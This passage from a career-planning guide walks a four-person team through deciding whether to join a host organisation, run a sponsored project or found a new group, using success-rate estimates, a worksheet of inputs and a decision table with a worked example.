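If three-quarters of groups like the four survive for two years and a third of the survivors succeed, *p* is 25%. If half of the survivors succeed, *p* is 38% and founding is worth about 6.8. If a fifth succeed, *p* is 15% and founding is worth 2.7. The survival rate may be too high for the four. Ambitious Impact researches the ideas, chooses its founders and trains them for eight weeks, and about 85% of participants then find money for their first year.

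An organisation with a good plan can still fail. Kagel says that co-founders often break up or work together badly. *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* attributes the end of an American advocacy group partly to hiring mistakes and partly to funders' decisions. Arkose had applied to all the major funders interested in its kind of work before it closed. The four should therefore tell somebody outside the group how much money they have and how long they have worked together, then ask that person to estimate *p* separately.

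### The worksheet

For each input, the group writes down a low value, a best guess and a high value, all for the same people and the same period.

| Input | Question | Where to find evidence |
|---|---|---|
| G, output at the host | What would we finish there in two years? | The planned work; a paid trial with the whole team |
| M, supervision and other resources used | Who would supervise us, and what would they stop doing? | The future manager; the host's computing budget |
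| R, output of the people hired instead | Whom would the host hire, and when could they start? | Its last hiring round; how long similar posts stayed open |
| D, what those people do otherwise | Do they have other offers in the field? | The host's recruiters; fellowship programmes |
| *p*, chance of success | How many similar groups met our definition of success? | Full lists of past projects from sponsors and incubators, including closed ones; an outsider's estimate |
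| S, value of success | Who would act differently because of us, and would somebody else have caused that anyway? | Named users; rival teams; results of the most similar organisation |
| F, value of failure | What would still be useful if we stopped after two years? | Founders of closed groups; whether anyone still uses their work |
| C, displacement | Who would have had our money, staff and advisers' time? | Funders, asked whether they divide a fixed sum; mentors |
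| H, expected harm | What could go wrong, how likely is it, and who would suffer? | The five advisers from the check for harm |

The group then calculates J, I and the value of a sponsored project from the best guesses. It repeats the calculation with the low and high values of *p* and S. As a rule of thumb, a lead of less than two units, which is a quarter of the four people's working time, is too small to rely on.

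| Result | Next step |
|---|---|
| Joining leads both other options by two units or more | Join |
| The gap between joining and the best other option is under two units, and the host will hold its offer | Run a trial, then recalculate |
| The gap is under two units, but the host won't wait | Join, or shorten the trial to fit the deadline |
| A sponsored project leads joining by two units or more and is at least as good as founding | Start a sponsored project, with the stop rules in its first budget |
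| Founding leads both other options by two units or more, after a successful trial | Found an organisation |

With best guesses of 5.0, 4.5 and 5.0, the four should run a trial if the host will wait. If the trial is right four times in five, a pass would raise *p* from 25% to 57% and a failure would lower it to 8%. Both changes may be somewhat smaller, because the four can learn little in thirteen weeks about whether the money will last or whether they will still get on in two years. If the host tells them that its posts would otherwise stay empty for lack of applicants, J rises to 7.0 and they should join. If it would have filled all four posts anyway, with recruits like the two in the first estimate, J falls to 3.0 and they should look for a sponsor.
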